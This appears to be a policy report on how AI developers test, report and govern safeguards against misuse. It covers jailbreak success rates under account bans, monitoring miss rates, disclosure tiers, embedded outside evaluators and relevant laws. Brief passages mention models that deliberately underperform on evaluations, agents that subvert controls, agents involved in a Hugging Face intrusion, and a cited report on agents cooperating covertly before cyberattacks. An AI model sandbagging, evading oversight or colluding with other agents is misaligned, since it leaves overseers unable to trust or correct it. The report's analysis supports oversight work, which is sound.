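In its 2025 project with AISI, OpenAI switched off account bans and sometimes individual safeguards. This helps testers find faults, but the results can understate how well the whole system works. Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the account closed. With bans switched off, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. With bans on, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is:

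0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%

In this example, bans stop nearly four out of five attackers, which a test without bans would not show. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 90% chance of success. The system's strength therefore depends heavily on how easily people can replace a closed account, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

GovAI wants developers to report separately on each main way they offer a model, because customers on different platforms or access tiers may get different safeguards. Otherwise, a single result for "the model" could cover both Fable and Mythos.

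### Safeguards that change before the results appear

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in the summer of 2026, first for cyber requests and then for biology, and released a successor by September. Results from safeguard tests run in the model's first week would soon have been out of date.

Developers also change the standards they set for themselves. Anthropic lists three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anyone checking whether the company followed its policy first has to find out which version applied.

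Automated tests like FAR.AI's are fast enough to keep up with new releases, partly because they leave out slower work, such as adaptive attacks, that would reveal more about the danger.

### Companies choose what to publish

Developers vary widely in how much detail they report about their tests. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared their reports in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to the July edition, one developer gave results for weapons-related tests with human scores for comparison, while another mentioned expert red-teaming but gave no figures or details. The November edition described Anthropic's cyber tests in detail, including 23 private challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. However, Anthropic's policy at the time set no formal cyber threshold against which readers could judge the scores.

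Even when several organisations publish figures for the same model, the figures can give opposite impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example:

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance with its policy on difficult cyber requests from real use | About 98% |
| OpenAI | High-risk cyber cases caught by its monitoring system | 80.6% |
| FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks among 1,500 fixed attacks | None |
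| AISI | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests | Found in every round, often within hours |

All four results can be correct. But a company that publishes only the first gives its readers no hint of the last.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify that companies keep their commitments.

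### Five practices, unevenly studied

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published in August 2026, describes five current practices. Developers filter training data and use post-training to change how the model behaves. When they offer the model to users, they monitor its use and control who has access. They also test the model before release, which the review treats as governance because the results inform the decision to release and the choice of safeguards. The published evidence on these practices is very uneven.

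Data filtering is the easiest safeguard to study in a controlled experiment, because researchers can train otherwise similar models with and without the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small models, and Moonshot made a less complete comparison with a much larger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such methods can build strong safeguards into models, but warns that the experiments can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence that filtering will work elsewhere.

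Post-training includes refusal training and adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and teach it to resist. Nearly all leading models now go through adversarial training, but developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it. One public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, which is a useful training set but can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages that were rare in their training data. Tests in English may therefore overstate how well a model is protected in a language such as Swahili.

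Monitoring gives developers an enormous amount of real data, but they don't know how much of it is misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

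The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If, for example, that classifier finds 60% of all misuse and raises no false alarms, self-assessment could catch anywhere from 47% of all misuse (78% of 60%) to 87% (if it also catches everything the other classifier misses). Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed since June. That is a point in its favour, but it also means that Anthropic's earlier monitoring had a substantial gap.

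Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a monitoring tool that entered public beta in November for customers with zero data retention. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This is a sensible compromise on privacy, but it leaves the records an independent researcher would need scattered among many companies.

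The argument for access control is strong in principle. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer who is asking from the text of the request, where anyone can lie. It proposes sorting the model's output into risk categories and then checking whether the user has the right verification, such as a confirmed link to an institution. The title overstates the case, because Anthropic's cases show that criminals steal the keys of verified customers. To judge how well vetting works, researchers would need to know how many dishonest applicants get in and how many honest members lose their keys.

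Evaluations before release are the most visible of the five practices, but they mostly measure how dangerous a model is rather than how well its safeguards work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight companies after Claude Opus 4 came out and found that the most common tests were publicly described benchmarks, which models quickly mastered and whose relation to real danger was uncertain. Outside evaluators could add better evidence, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get little time and limited access and information.

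### What secrecy protects

Developers have a good reason to keep some of this evidence private, because a full description of a weakness can help someone exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also mentions attention hazards, where publication draws people towards a dangerous idea they might otherwise have overlooked. It proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests:

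| Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations of the study |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
| Private recipients | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

There is a very strong case for keeping a working jailbreak secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a failure rate. Publishing a monitor's miss rate might help an attacker choose between companies, but it doesn't explain how to get past the monitor. It also helps customers and governments, and puts pressure on the company with the worst figure. Even the developers' own association classifies main findings and limitations as information to be made public.

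Companies may also keep evidence private because it would embarrass them. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding the examples that lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring, but the public can't tell whether it did. The best answer is for companies to keep attack methods secret, publish their success rates, and let someone independent see what has been withheld.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that hide the evaluator's prompts from the developer. OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, demonstrated secure computation with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. It used GPT-2, a very old model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test.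 A later project with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published its method but no score. The technique is promising, but the public has so far learned nothing from it about any frontier model's safeguards.

### Standards for reporting

A reporting standard is an easier remedy. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about its tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among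 the most detailed available, so the comparison is weak evidence about developers who publish less.

STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, so a developer could follow it fully without disclosing how often its classifiers fail. GovAI's proposed standard for biological safeguards would fill this gap by having developers use shared benchmarks and report false positives, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs after a bypass. Developers could publish most of this without revealing any jailbreaks.

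Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary of SecureBio's findings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies promised to give outside evaluators access to their internal work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this access. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo is an outside evaluator and has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is right, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

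AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) came out on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

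Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

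Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stricter than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI says the agreements meet a different set of commitments, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Limited access matters because an evaluator with a fixed scope may be unable to follow a problem into another part of the company. In August, for example, METR could examine the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face but not the controls that had failed.

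Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on one of the four agreements. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers can then tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was not allowed to look.

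Access alone won't produce good evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* puts it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo's pilot and GovAI's minimum programme also focus mainly on misalignment and agents inside the company, so neither would establish how well a biology classifier blocks a determined novice.

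Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

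The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company may legitimately discipline staff who mishandle confidential information, but employees who can't tell what counts as mishandling will probably say less to evaluators. Written rules on what staff may share would protect both the company and its employees.

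### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to describe their safeguards and report serious incidents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that, for weapons and cyber misuse, governments have so far largely enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A 2025 Code of Practice explains how developers can comply, and for the most advanced models it covers evaluations, risk mitigation, security and incident reports. According to Apollo Research (2026), evaluations under the code must be scientifically rigorous and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Developers must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. But Charnock and colleagues point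 out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on Bengio and colleagues' work.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but not to show that a classifier stops a given share of attacks. Covino and colleagues judge that even the intrusion at Hugging Face probably fell below the law's reporting threshold. South Korea's law places requirements on "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, so whether they apply depends mainly on where people use a system. China's national framework for AI safety is non-binding guidance.

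Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing teams, but Britain has no legal power to make companies cooperate with it. The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 18 November 2026) lists this among the gaps in British regulation, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of evidence before release. Anthropic was therefore free to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

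Some developers say they want stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. A safety case would at least require a company to state what its safeguards are supposed to achieve, so others could check whether they achieve it.

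The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its own framework for evaluating frontier models.

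Legally required testing produces evidence only if the testers have time to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in an earlier American proposal that would have required CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released it if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have let models through untested.
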